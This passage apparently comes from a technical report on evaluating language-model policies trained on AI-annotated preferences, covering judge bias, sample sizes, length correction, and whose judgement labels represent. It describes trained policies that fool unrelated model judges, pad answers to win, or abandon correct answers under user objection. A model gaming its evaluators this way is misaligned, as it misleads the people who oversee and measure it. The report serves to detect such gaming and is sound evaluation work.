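The evidence is strongest for summaries, which people scored, and for problems with known answers. For open-ended chat, much of the evidence depends on GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 may favour models trained on GPT-labelled data, and this possible bias cast doubt on Olmo's AlpacaEval score.

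Three popular chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, used GPT-4 to evaluate models that had learned from GPT models. Li and colleagues found that Vicuna, one such family, ranked 1.33 places higher on average on AlpacaEval than on LMArena, where people vote. This is weak evidence because the comparison included only three Vicuna models.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) trains policies with either a small Qwen model or gpt-oss-20b as the annotator, then scores them with gpt-oss-120b, which the paper calls an external grader. The grader is from the same model family as gpt-oss-20b, so its scores could favour that annotator over the Qwen model.

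### A test plan

The team should list every model that wrote answers, labelled pairs or trained the reward model, then choose an evaluator from a model family that none of them belong to. This evaluator and the original annotator should both compare the trained model with its starting model on the same held-out prompts. If the improvement is much larger when judged by the annotator than by the new evaluator, the trained model has probably learned some of the annotator's biases.

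Judging 5,000 prompts in both orders takes 10,000 calls per evaluator, which cost about $150 at the frontier rates assumed earlier. If the two evaluators disagree on 38% of prompts, as GPT-4.1 and Gemini did in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), the gap between their win rates has a margin of error of about 1.7 points, small enough to detect leakage of the size found with DPO. With 500 prompts, the margin would be 5.4 points.

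An evaluator's verdicts can also change between runs. When Yorke reran GPT-4.1 with identical settings on 500 Arena-Hard prompts, the total score moved by about a point, but 21.2% of the outcomes changed. A team should therefore run each evaluation at least twice, ignore differences of about a point, and not draw conclusions from single verdicts.

#### The human sample

The policy trained by Liu and colleagues also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in its training, so an unrelated evaluator isn't enough. People need to compare some answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote them. The earlier formula for fidelity gives the margin of error, with the win rate in place of $F$.

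With 400 prompts and a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is 4.9 percentage points. A policy that wins 56% of these comparisons is probably better than its starting model, but one that wins 53% may not be. With the 50 prompts that Yuan and colleagues checked, the margin is 14 points.

Smaller improvements take more prompts to detect. Ansari and colleagues calculate that a team needs about 114 prompts for a 90% chance of detecting a true win rate of 65%. The same method gives about 260 prompts for 60% and 1,050 for 55%. Having three people judge each of 400 prompts costs $1,200 at a dollar per judgement. The extra judges make each verdict more reliable, but the margin of error still depends mainly on the number of prompts.

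#### Length and correctness

A simple correction for length fits the recorded wins to

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\left(\alpha + \lambda \log_2 \frac{L_{\text{policy}}}{L_{\text{start}}}\right)$$

where $L$ is the length of each model's answer, $\lambda$ measures the advantage of length, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ is the estimated win rate at equal length. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 0.6, a policy whose answers are twice as long wins 67% of the time, but only 52% at equal length. The correction can go too far when longer answers contain useful information, so the team should report both figures.

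For mathematics, code and exact instructions, a program should check the answers. The $z$ test for control pairs works here too. If the policy fails 60 problems that the starting model solved and solves 90 that the starting model failed, $z$ is about −2.4, which suggests a real improvement. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) recommends that a failed mechanical check always override a model's approval. The source of the answer key also matters. In Wahi's code-quality benchmark, people scored 15 of the 54 code directories, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the rest.

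#### Safety and honesty

An average score can hide a loss of safety, as the jailbreak tests on delta pairs showed. The team should compare the policy with its starting model on harmful requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and questions with a false premise. It should also test whether the policy abandons correct answers when a user objects. These tests need many prompts, because even a policy that fails none of 300 prompts could have a true failure rate as high as 1%.

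The results are most useful together:

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The annotator reports a gain, but the unrelated evaluator and people don't | The policy learned the annotator's taste |
| Both models report a gain, but people don't | The policy writes answers that mislead models |
| Everyone reports a gain, but it disappears at equal length | The policy mainly writes longer answers |
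| Everyone reports a gain, but accuracy falls | The answers sound better and are less correct |

### What a label stands for when no person gave it

Whom to choose for the human sample depends on whose judgement the labels are supposed to match. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles for human annotators. They can extend the designers' preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge, and the designers may overrule them. They can provide evidence about facts or about a community's views. Or they can have authority to settle a question on the public's behalf, so their decision counts even when the designers disagree.

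An annotator model that follows a team's written criteria applies the team's judgement to whatever the criteria cover. For everything else, it relies on preferences from its own training. A team that uses GPT-4o is therefore partly applying the judgement of OpenAI's staff and labellers. The team can look for differences from its own judgement by labelling a few hundred pairs itself and reading the ones on which GPT-4o disagrees.

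A model's labels can also be evidence if someone has measured its accuracy on the kind of question being labelled, such as whether a medicine's dosage is correct. Coyne refers to Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that the majority vote of a large group is very likely to be right if each voter is right more often than not and the voters make their mistakes independently. One model tends to repeat the same mistake, so the theorem doesn't apply to 60,000 labels from one model as it would to independent votes from 60,000 people.

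Labels about community standards should record how opinion is divided. If 60% of people find a joke offensive and 40% don't, labels from many people can preserve that split, but an annotator model that always gives the majority view will label the joke offensive every time.

Authority is the hardest annotator role for a model to fill. According to Coyne, annotators can have authority if they are a representative sample of the population whose decisions the designers have agreed to accept. A language model is not such a sample, however accurately it predicts what people would say. The public can still take part earlier in the process, as in Collective Constitutional AI, where a representative group chooses the principles and the model only applies them.

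In ordinary Constitutional AI, the designers choose the principles and the model interprets them using what it learned from human writing. Coyne thinks this mixture is often incoherent, because the designers' preferences can conflict with an independent standard. He makes an exception when the designers aim to follow that standard. A company that wants "harmful" to mean what most people mean by it can write the principle and let a model apply it without contradiction, if it checks the model's judgments against those people's.

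Coyne recommends labelling different kinds of questions separately, which also suggests whom to recruit for the human sample. The company's staff can judge tone, clinicians should judge dosages, and a representative group should judge what is offensive. For political controversies, he favours binding public input, which no accuracy test can replace. He also warns against presenting the designers' choices as independent judgement, because this makes the designers seem less responsible. His warning also applies to a company that writes the criteria, chooses the annotator model and then describes the labels as the model's verdict.
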